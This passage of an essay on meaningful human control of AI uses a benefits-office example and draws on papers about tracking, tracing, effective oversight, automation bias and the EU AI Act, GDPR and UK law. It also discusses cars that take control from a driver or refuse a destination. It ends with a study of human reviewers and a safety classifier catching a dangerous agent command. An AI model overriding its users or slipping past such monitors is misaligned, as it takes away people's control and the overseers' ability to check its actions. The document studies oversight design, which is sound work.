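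Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on an argument by the military lawyer Mark Roorda. NATO has procedures for choosing targets and the means of attacking them. Roorda argues that if commanders follow these properly, they will send out an autonomous weapon only where it can be expected to behave as they intend, and nobody needs to approve the attack itself. If a commander sends it somewhere else, the commander is clearly responsible for that decision. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, disagrees. He thinks a human operator must decide to begin each individual attack, close to the time it happens.

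Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since people can control events distant from them in time and space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge whether it could comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once. She could follow an official procedure that requires her to understand all this and still not understand it. On their account, people are therefore still indispensable, though not necessarily at the moment when each output takes effect.

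The same could be true of the benefits office. It could suspend benefits automatically, but only after payroll records confirm that a claimant has left, and under a manager who has tested the process and answers for it. Those suspensions might be under better control than ones that go through a clerk who approves everything.

### The car that brakes perfectly

Any action can have many reasons behind it. In a 2020 paper on automated vehicles, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio consider a car about to steer right. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes their explanation that the driver intends to leave the highway because she wants to go home, where she plans to go to bed early so that she can do well at work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the reasons nearest to the action proximal. These tend to be simpler and closer to it in time. They call the more general plans and goals behind them distal.

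Suppose a driver tells her car to take her home, and she cares much more about arriving safely than quickly. The car stops smoothly at every red light and never hits anything, but it takes an icy mountain road to save four minutes. An engineer who tested only the brakes would find that the car did exactly what the driver wanted each time she wanted to stop. The car responds to her proximal reasons, such as wanting to stop at a light, but does not respond to her distal reason, wanting to arrive safely, which is why she cared about the brakes.

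Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that when reasons conflict, the system should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their example of Lucy, who asks to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction ahead and Lucy does not slow down, so the car takes back control, putting her safety ahead of her wish to drive.

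The rule works for Lucy but would be oppressive if designers applied it everywhere. A plan to go to bed early is also a more distal reason than wanting to turn left for the pub, but few people would want a car that wouldn't make the turn for that reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave open which distal reasons a system should track, as a question on which reasonable people may disagree.

In the benefits office, the clerk's proximal reason is to clear today's list of flagged payments. Her distal reason is to pay people what the law entitles them to. A system that helps her clear the list in half the time may, like the car with the perfect brakes, respond to the first reason but not the second.

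### Whose reasons count?

The word "reason" has two meanings, and Veluwenkamp argues that work on meaningful human control has mostly relied on the wrong one. A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts, and on a standard view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If the day turns out to be sunny, she had a motivating reason but no normative one.

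Researchers who apply the tracking condition to vehicles or smart homes often describe it as following people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp objects that this departs from the theory of guidance control. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on strong motivating reasons every day, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If a person needs to be able to respond to such normative reasons to have control, so does a system.

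Suppose the manager of the benefits office wants to stop paying emigrants and believes that anyone with an outbound flight and no return flight has emigrated. Software that suspends those people's payments follows her motivating reasons exactly, but it does not follow the normative reason to keep paying the family, which is that they are at home.

This interpretation seems to give the wrong answer about the commander who deliberately makes an unlawful attack. No good reason supports the attack, so the weapon does not appear to track normative reasons, yet she is clearly to blame. The best reply is probably that tracking reasons requires only the capacity to respond to them. The commander is part of the system, she could recognise the reasons against attacking, and the weapon would not have been used if she had acted on them.

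Normative reasons create another problem, because they may belong to nobody in particular. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative, meaning that it is mine and not yours. If I should visit her because it would make the world happier, the reason is agent-neutral, because anyone who could cause the same happiness shares it. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

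Some supporters of the tracking condition hope to use it to identify who is responsible, on the view that the person whose reasons the system follows is in control. Veluwenkamp points out that this cannot work if reasons are agent-neutral. The family's entitlement is equally a reason for the clerk, the manager, the software developer and the minister to leave the payment alone. Even if a system tracked that reason perfectly, this would not show which of them is in control.

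Veluwenkamp sees three ways to avoid this problem. Supporters could deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit engineers to one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then lose the support of the theory of guidance control. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to identify the responsible person. He considers the last option the most plausible, and it fits the office well. We can then use tracking to judge whether the office stops the right payments, and tracing to identify who has to answer when it stops a payment wrongly.

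Kozlovski doubts that systems should track only normative reasons. A gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. He has good reason not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Perhaps a person's freedom to choose his destination is itself a normative reason that the car should respect. Other researchers propose that designers decide in advance which moral considerations a system may take into account. A car designed this way could refuse to drive across a neighbour's flower bed without judging where its passengers want to go.

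### One phrase, several purposes

Scott Robbins complains in *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023) that people use the phrase as if everyone understood it, although proposals for achieving meaningful human control differ widely. Asaro's human operator, Roorda's targeting procedure and the tracking and tracing conditions support his point. For example, an army could follow Roorda's procedure while using a weapon that Asaro would ban.

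Diplomats may find this vagueness useful, since states can endorse a phrase together before they agree on what it requires, but engineers cannot build to a vague requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that they offered their two conditions to give designers something definite. The conditions do so only in part, because they leave others to decide which reasons are relevant, whose they are and how reliably a system must respond to them. Two people could accept the whole account and still disagree about whether a given benefits system passes, though they would know what they were disagreeing about.

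In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), Jovana Davidovic argues that people who call for human control often fail to say what it is for. They may want safety, responsibility or respect for human dignity, among other things, and each purpose can require a different arrangement. Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide when to stop payments. If the office wants fewer mistakes, an automatic check against payroll records may prevent more of them than a clerk would. If it wants someone to be responsible, it needs a person who understands the system and accepts that role. A family might reasonably want a person to hear their side before their payments stop, even if that person would make no fewer errors than the software.

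The account of tracking and tracing answers Davidovic fairly clearly, because its purpose is to avoid unreasonable risks and to keep people responsible, but it serves some purposes better than others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three objections to autonomous weapons: they cannot make the distinctions the laws of war demand, they leave nobody responsible, and it is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies. Tracking addresses the first objection and tracing the second. Neither does much to address the third, which the Holy See has raised and which would apply even to a flawless weapon under a well-informed commander.

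### When weighing reasons does not settle the matter

Kozlovski raises a difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed on the purpose of control and on which reasons count. Tracking seems to require a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. But sometimes the reasons do not favour any one option, and more information might not help. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the question, and it obviously wouldn't.

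Kozlovski's most vivid example is a mutiny by soldiers over unpaid wages and long service. Their commanding officer must decide whether to negotiate or punish them, and how harsh any punishment should be, taking into account justice, deterrence, reconciliation and the state of the unit. A programmer could give each of these a number and calculate the ideal response, but Kozlovski thinks this would be absurd because they have no common unit and the programmer would have to invent one. He makes the same criticism of the scale of proximal and distal reasons, insofar as it scores each reason.

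The problem also affects tracing. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A, when the reasons equally permit giving it to patient B. The doctor has to be able to justify the choice. If the system reports that A is younger, that is a true consideration in A's favour, but B may have been waiting longer or have three children. The doctor needs to know how the system weighed these factors against each other, and why it weighed them that way.

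Supporters of the tracking condition could reply that it only forbids a system from choosing options that the reasons rule out. The officer must not have a soldier shot for grumbling, but several milder responses may all be acceptable. This reply seems right, and it weakens the objection to the tracking condition. The doctor's problem is harder, because patient B's family will ask why the organ went to A, and saying that both choices were permissible is a poor answer.

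Some theorists would have AI systems make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski notes that this could make the systems nearly useless if the cases are common. The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more promising idea. She thinks that when the reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason to choose it. A hospital could do something similar by deciding openly that, in close cases, the patient who has waited longest comes first. The doctor could then explain the choice, and people who disliked the policy would know whom to argue with. If the preference exists only in a system's numerical weights, the hospital has a policy that no one decided on.

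Much of the benefits office's work does not raise this problem. The question of whether the family is entitled to its payment usually has a right answer, which depends on the law and the facts. But the office must also decide whether to suspend a payment before or after making enquiries, and that means weighing money lost to fraud against hardship for honest claimants. Reasonable people could choose either, so someone with the authority to decide should do so and be prepared to defend the decision.

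### Which condition fails first in the benefits office?

Suppose the family flew abroad for a holiday and came home by ferry. The system's travel data don't include the ferry trip, much as HMRC's data missed returns over the Irish land border. The system meets one of Nozick's two conditions, because it would have recommended suspension if the family had really emigrated. It fails the other, because it recommends suspension even though they are at home and entitled to the money. Its recommendation depends on the flights, just as the classifier's output depended on the snow.

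At this point the office could still meet the tracking condition, because the clerk is part of it and might find a recent payslip. If she has only the recommendation, her approval also depends on the flights. Being right about 99% of claimants does little to fix this, because the system may still be wrong about nearly everyone who comes home by ferry. In that case, the office does not track entitlement for those families.

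Tracking therefore fails first, and the tracing condition may still hold when the clerk clicks "approve". Tracing requires only one person who is in a position to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. A manager who could have learned about the ferries by asking the provider may well be such a person. If she did ask and ran the system anyway, she is responsible for the result in much the same way as the commander with the unlawful weapon.

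Tracing fails if the knowledge and the sense of responsibility end up with different people. An analyst at the provider knows that the data leave out ferries but assumes that the clerks check every case. The manager accepts that suspensions are her responsibility, but the provider has assured her that the travel data are complete, and she cannot test that. The clerk is like Herbert, a hiring executive in a case Kozlovski discusses. Herbert rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited system that, unknown to him, is biased against Black women. He can explain why he trusted the system but not why it rejected her, so he does little more than pass on its advice.

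The two failures need different fixes. Training the manager and making the provider disclose what its data leave out would give the family someone to hold responsible. But their payment would still stop unless somebody added the ferry records or gave the clerk another way to find out they were home.

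## What a reviewer needs in order to control a single suggestion

Suppose the clerk has only one suggestion to review and a whole morning to do it. The system recommends suspending the payment to the family who flew abroad and came home by ferry. If she gets it wrong, she cannot blame her workload.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what she would need. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she has:

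- causal power, meaning that she can make a difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out; and
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do what her role is for.

How much of each a reviewer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. A university admissions officer may need only the power to disregard a system's ranking and report any fault to the provider.

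### One condition missing at a time

The clerk might find the family's ferry tickets in the file and click "reject", but the money stops anyway because nobody connected that button to the payment system. She lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option because it only seems to let her change anything. They distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting an entire production line for no reason.

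Now suppose the button works, but the file contains only the flight record and a risk score. The clerk is careful and wants to pay people what they are owed. But she lacks epistemic access. Nothing in the file suggests that the family came home, so she approves the suspension.

Or suppose she has read the tickets in the file and means to reject the suggestion. But she has been up for two nights with a sick child, and out of habit she presses "approve", as she has hundreds of times before. Here she lacks self-control. Sterz and colleagues also mention drugs, seizures and work so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it. Speed alone does not remove self-control. They count it as a real decision when a worker hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone.

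Lastly, the clerk may lack only fitting intentions. She is alert and well informed, and her button works, but she dislikes people from the country where the family was born. She reads the tickets, sees that the family is entitled to its money, and approves the suspension anyway.

The hostile clerk is the easiest to blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, and sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An office that only wanted somebody to hold responsible could employ this clerk, but the family would have no protection.

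Epistemic access is better defined as being in a position to know than as actually knowing. If it required actual knowledge, the clerk could escape responsibility by leaving the file shut. She was in a position to know because the ferry tickets were in an unopened folder on her desk.

### Time, authority and freedom to refuse

Whether a reviewer meets these conditions depends largely on her employer. Sterz and colleagues point out that a lack of time mostly limits what a reviewer can know, but in extreme cases it also removes her power to act, for example when she has only a split second to override an output.

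A reviewer also needs the authority to act and needs to know that they have it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019. The fire detection system worked, but it sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty was alone and on his third day in the job. He had to send a guard on a six-minute climb to check the attic, and the guard went to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager did not answer. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The employee could have called the fire brigade himself, but he had neither the training nor the support to do so with confidence.

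Unlike a clerk who lacks authority, one who fears a penalty from her supervisor can still click "reject". She has an unattractive option rather than a pseudo-option, but she is less willing to use it. Her fear may partly excuse her, but it does not help the family. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even a mild burden, such as having to file a report for every override, may lead reviewers to let the system's output stand if they think they would have no good explanation to put in the report.

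Employers can also give a reviewer conflicting aims. Sterz and colleagues imagine a hiring manager whose job is to prevent unfairness and also to interview only the best candidates. If he can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look less suitable, his two duties conflict. A benefits clerk would be in a similar position if her bonus depended on how much money she saved.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make reviewers more likely to have fitting intentions, although designers may be unable to stop people with ill intent. That seems sensible, but a supervisor who stood by the clerk when she refused a suggestion that turned out to be right would probably help her more than a well-designed screen.

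### Why knowledge is the hardest condition to meet

An office can give its clerk most of these things without knowing anything about the family. It can test the reject button, give her time to rest and tell her in writing that she may refuse. But it can't give her the knowledge she needs without finding out whether this particular suggestion is wrong, and if it already knew that, it would not need her review.

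Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often buy a system because they expect it to do better than people, and then ask the same people to catch its mistakes.

The clerk could use several kinds of knowledge, and some can stand in for others. If she has the family's ferry tickets, she does not need to understand the software. If she has no tickets but knows that the travel data leave out ferries, she can at least write to the family before she stops their money. If she knows only how the system calculates its score, she may follow every step and still not suspect that a journey is missing from the input. Sterz and colleagues make a related criticism of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that reviewers can interpret a system's output but does not mention its input.

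The suggestion can also make it harder for the clerk to use what she knows. A judge who sees a score that puts a defendant at high risk of reoffending becomes more likely to think the risk is high, because the score draws attention to the evidence that fits it. Psychologists call this anchoring. One remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss is to make people think about a case for some time before they decide, which seems to reduce the effect but makes people like the system less. Another is to hide the system's output until the reviewer has formed her own view. The clerk might read the family's file first and write down whether she thinks they are in the country.

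A system that is nearly always right makes the problem worse in one respect, because it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work. A long run without trouble can also lead to what researchers call "learned carelessness". Training can help if it includes examples in which the system is wrong, so that people learn what its errors look like. But Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as inconsistent, both on training and on telling reviewers how confident the system is.

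### Whose decision is it without the reasons?

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a suggestion is often not directly morally responsible for the decision she bases on it. Their example is Herbert, a hiring manager who follows a biased system without knowing that it is biased.

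The argument begins with the fact that one action can have several descriptions. If a woman flips a light switch and unforeseeably electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting an applicant called April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her as a Black woman. The system is accredited and he has good grounds for trusting it, so his ignorance is not his fault.

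An explanation could change this. Suppose the system showed that April's university, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily against her. None of these refers to her race, but Herbert might recognise the university as historically Black and the postcode as that of a mostly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how the system had ranked otherwise similar candidates. If he went ahead without checking, he would be in a position to know that he might be discriminating, and it would be fair to blame him.

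Baum and colleagues then make Herbert's situation harder. He has read the ten best applications himself and puts April in the top three because of her work experience, her grades from Yale, her time abroad and a foreign language. The system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with these qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's own reasons are good but not conclusive, and he cannot tell which explanation is right, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. This would be true even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring badly, since he would not know which choice would do it.

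Baum and colleagues conclude that a system without explanations adds nothing when it agrees with the human. If it disagrees and the human has no conclusive reasons of their own, the human can no longer bear responsibility for the decision, which is what they were there to do.

The claim about agreement seems too strong, since the benefits system would still save the clerk from searching thousands of records herself. The claim about disagreement is more convincing, but Baum and colleagues accept that a reviewer can sometimes settle a disagreement by looking at who has been right more often. Herbert can rarely do so, because he never finds out how the people he rejected would have performed. The benefits office eventually finds out which families were entitled to their money, though a good overall record would give the clerk little evidence about families who travel by ferry.

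Explanations therefore matter most when the reviewer's own evidence is weak. A clerk who has last week's payslip from a local employer can reject the suggestion without an explanation, but one who has only the suggestion needs to know what it is based on.

### What kind of explanation, and does it help?

Baum and colleagues recommend explanations that give the system's motivating reasons, even if those reasons are mistaken. The clerk would know what to check after reading "No return flight, so probably living abroad", but not after reading "risk score: 87". Baum and colleagues call a piece of information a reason if it played the right part in producing the recommendation, without assuming that software reasons as people do.

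But an explanation can reassure people who should be suspicious. A clerk who would have questioned a bare score of 87 may relax when she reads that the family left eleven months ago and has no return flight. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If that happens in the benefits office, the clerks will feel better informed, but more families will lose money they are owed.

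This is a serious objection to using explanations as a safeguard, but a weaker one to the argument about responsibility. Baum and colleagues claim that an explanation puts the reviewer in a position to know what she is doing. She may still fail to use it. If the screen shows that the system considered only flights, and she knows that many local families travel by ferry, she is more to blame for approving the suspension than she would have been without the explanation, but the family is no better off. An office that wants to protect claimants should therefore test whether explanations help its clerks reject *wrong* suggestions, not just ask whether the clerks find them helpful.

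Some philosophers give explanations a less central place. Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's view that they are neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps, but argues that giving a reviewer access to the system's reasons will in many cases be an effective way to meet the tracing condition. The clerk with the payslip does not need an explanation, and having one is not enough for the clerk who reads it and ignores it.

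### How much can a yes or no change?

So far the clerk has only been able to approve or reject a suggestion. Chiodo and colleagues ask what difference it would make if she could do more, and they borrow an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An "oracle machine" is an imaginary computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the human as the oracle. They mean that a programmer cannot know in advance what people will answer and has to design the machine around that, not that people are always right.

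Some questions make no difference to the result. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results. Suppose a machine has to find a whole number *n*, given only that *n* is the sum of two other whole numbers, *m* and *k*. Asking whether *m* is even does not narrow down *n*, because *k* could be anything. Asking next whether *k* is even does, because the two answers together determine whether *n* is even. Whether a question matters therefore depends on the whole calculation, however important the question sounds.

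They then distinguish three arrangements by the number of real queries:

- In *trivial monitoring* there are none. The machine arrives at its result without the person, who can only let it through or stop it.
- In an *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In an *involved interaction* there are several, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the machine continues its work after each answer. This is a Turing reduction.

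A route planner can work in three ways. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or let him choose among the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable routes. Or he can tell it that he wants to visit his sibling, and it can ask when he has to arrive, what he needs to bring and whether anyone is coming with him. It might then suggest taking the train, or going on another day, closer to the sibling's birthday.

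On this classification, the clerk's choice between "approve" and "reject" is trivial monitoring, the lowest of the three, although it is what most people imagine when they hear of a human in the loop. That seems a little harsh. Chiodo and colleagues do not count stopping the machine as one of its possible results. This makes sense for the driver, who still has no route after rejecting the only one offered. But when the clerk rejects a suspension, the family keeps its income, which is a result for them. If we describe the system's task as deciding between "suspend" and "keep paying", the clerk's choice between the same two buttons is an endpoint action.

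The classification is more useful for showing what she cannot do. With two buttons, she cannot suspend half of the payment or ask the family for proof before deciding. She also cannot correct the system's assumption that they are abroad, so it may flag them again next month. With a longer menu, she could choose to write to the family first. In an involved interaction, the system might ask her whether the file shows any travel by land or sea and use her answer before making a recommendation. The ferry tickets would then affect the recommendation itself, not just whether she accepts it.

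Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction as having the greatest potential for safety, partly because each question shows the person some of what the machine is doing. They also recognise that people, unlike abstract oracles, have practical limits. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is formally almost the same as one choice from a list of 1,048,576 combinations, but a person can answer the questions and could not realistically read the list. A long exchange may also give a false impression of close attention if the person answers without thinking.

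If each answer affects what the machine asks next, investigators may also be unable to tell which answer led to a mistake, even with a full record. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off: the more the process reveals about its steps, the harder it becomes to say who caused the outcome. "Unavoidable" may be too strong. If the clerk told the system that the family had not travelled by ferry while their tickets lay in front of her, the record would show fairly clearly that the mistake was hers. But the trade-off is plausible when dozens of reasonable answers combine to produce a bad result.

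More chances to intervene do not give the clerk more information, either. If nothing in the office shows that the family came home, she still has to guess whether they did.

### An experiment with drones

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how the number of options affects a reviewer's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos, each with a sound that signalled a critical situation such as bad weather. Ten seconds after the sound, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI system left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

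In the first nine rounds, the system never greyed out the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one bad outcome. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how morally responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in each other group. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six actions to choose from made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups either. The findings on the AI system's responsibility are unclear, because the abstract reports no change but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

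Accuracy followed the same pattern. The group with one action made better, faster decisions than the others, but cutting six actions to four or two brought no detectable improvement. So only the restriction that left people no choice made the drone safer. Other tasks may differ. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that offer a short list of answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, and report that for certain tasks people choose more accurately from such a list than from all the possible answers.

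The participants with one action were in nearly the same position as the clerk, since they could accept or refuse the system's choice. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of 2,800 decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was because rejecting could not resolve the situation and so was only a pseudo-choice. The clerk's refusal does protect the family, so her sense of responsibility might be stronger than the participants', though the experiment doesn't show whether it would be.

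### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. They conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the last round casts doubt on this. Nobody in any group could have prevented that crash, yet the people with six useless actions felt more responsible for it than the people with one. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, they were no more responsible, because nobody had causal power over the crash. Some of that feeling may have come from earlier crashes that they could have prevented, but people may also feel responsible whenever they *seem* to have a choice.

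If so, an office could easily make its clerks feel responsible. It could remove "reject" and replace "approve" with two buttons, "suspend for 28 days" and "suspend until further notice". The clerk would have a decision to make and might well worry about it, but the family could not pay this month's rent under either option. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices, and they agree with Sterz and colleagues that these should not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

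The opposite mistake is also possible. A clerk who has read the ferry tickets and has a working reject button may approve the suspension because "the computer decided" and feel that it had little to do with her, but she is still responsible for it.

The feeling still matters because someone who expects to answer for a decision may pay more attention to it. But the study measured the feelings of online volunteers who had nothing real to lose and presumably little experience with drones, so its results are more useful for designing a screen than for deciding whom to blame.

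### What the law counts as involvement

Lawmakers have set rather different tests for when a person's part in an automated decision is real enough to count.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the design must enable reviewers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues match most of these requirements to their own conditions. They link understanding and interpretation to epistemic access, and reversing and stopping to causal power and self-control. Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the Act,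 because the Act regulates conduct rather than motives.

The benefits office does not yet have to comply. Annex III of the Act lists systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw benefits as high-risk. The rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards specifying the requirements were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

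Article 14 mainly concerns what a reviewer is *able* to do. A provider could satisfy it with an excellent interface, and the reviewer could still approve every suggestion without looking.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, by contrast, depends on what happens in practice. It covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA ended many people's long-held assumption that any human in the process was enough to avoid it. The banks relied on the agency's scores so heavily that, in the terms of Chiodo and colleagues, their role had slipped from an endpoint action into trivial monitoring. The British data protection regulator takes a similar approach in its guidance, expecting a person to weigh up and interpret the output before applying it to anyone.

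The SCHUFA test therefore identifies a reviewer who has causal power but never uses it. It is much less useful for determining what she must know, and it does not assess whether she is exhausted or afraid of her supervisor. It is also hard to apply to a single case. If the clerk approves one suspension, nobody can tell from the approval alone whether she weighed the evidence or would have approved anything.

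Chiodo and colleagues suggest that an involved interaction would have kept SCHUFA within the law, because the banks would have had to answer questions such as whether a customer's postcode was relevant to the score. That might have helped, but a busy bank could settle on a standard answer to each question.

Britain has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can add detail through regulations. The word could cover all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but the Act names none of them. How regulators and courts read the word matters because a family whose payment is stopped by a solely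 automated decision gains rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the result. The family would lose those rights if a clerk's token click counted as meaningful involvement.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. For human involvement to count, a person must:

1. know how to interpret and use the system's output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
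3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This test covers causal power and much of epistemic access. It also requires the reviewer to do the work, not just be able to do it, so a clerk who never opened the file would fail. The reference to "other information" is especially valuable because the system's output would never have included the ferry tickets. But it helps only if the information has reached the office, and the regulations apply to businesses, so a public benefits office would not have to meet them.

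None of these tests explicitly requires that a reviewer be free to refuse without being punished for it. The AI Act comes closest by requiring "support" for the people who carry out oversight. A clerk could understand the output, read the whole file and have written authority to reject the suggestion, but still approve it for fear of losing their job like the last colleague who refused one.

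## How often people catch a machine's errors

Even a clerk who has the power to reject a recommendation, the evidence to check it and a supportive supervisor may approve a wrong one. Researchers can measure reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations they reject. If the benefits system makes 100 wrong recommendations and the clerks reject 30, their catch rate is 30%, and 70 families lose money they are owed.

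### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice despite contrary evidence. The clerk makes a commission error if she approves the suspension with the ferry tickets in front of her. Police in Detroit made one when they arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

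Attention also fades. A long run without trouble makes reviewers careless, and watching for something that hardly ever happens is dull.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. A baggage screener who has not seen a knife for weeks gives up sooner on each bag than one who finds a knife in every second bag. Improving a system can therefore lower the catch rate of the people who check it. Suppose the benefits system used to make 1,000 wrong recommendations a month and the clerks caught 60% of them. After an upgrade it makes only 100, but the clerks now catch 20%. The claimants are still much better off, since 80 families a month lose money instead of 400, but the clerks now protect only 20 families a month instead of 600.

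The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower effect in 1983. Automation takes over the routine parts of a job and leaves people to supervise it and deal with its failures, but they learned to do that by doing the routine work. Citing her, Green says that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and cause skills to decline. A clerk who has only ever approved or rejected suggestions may not know what an ordinary family's file looks like, which her predecessor learned from ten years of assessing claims from scratch.

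### When deferring is reasonable

A reviewer may defer to a system without being lazy or biased. Suppose the benefits system is right about 99% of the payments it flags. The clerk, working from the file alone, is right about 95% of them, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. In a month with 10,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and she disagrees with 95 of those. She also disagrees with 495 of the 9,900 that are right, so she is right in only 95 of the 590 cases where they disagree, or about one in six.

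If a reviewer simply wants to be right as often as possible, she should defer to the system every time, but then she would catch none of its errors. As the system becomes more reliable, she has more reason to defer in each case and protects people less from its errors.

This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but paying an emigrant for another month usually does less harm than cutting off a family that then cannot pay its rent. If a wrongful suspension is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the clerk should reject the suggestion whenever she disagrees with it. Better still, the office could let her ask those 590 households for proof before stopping any money. The calculation also treats all her disagreements alike. If she knows the travel data leave out ferries, she has good reason to trust her judgement about a family with ferry tickets.

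### One dangerous command

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission for them by default. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace this default with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

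The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The testers also got worse as their sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

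Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest the same, though less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so an attentive person might approve just as many. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them probably just want something different, but they have at least considered the plan. They also know what they want better than the machine does, which makes a plan easier for them to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

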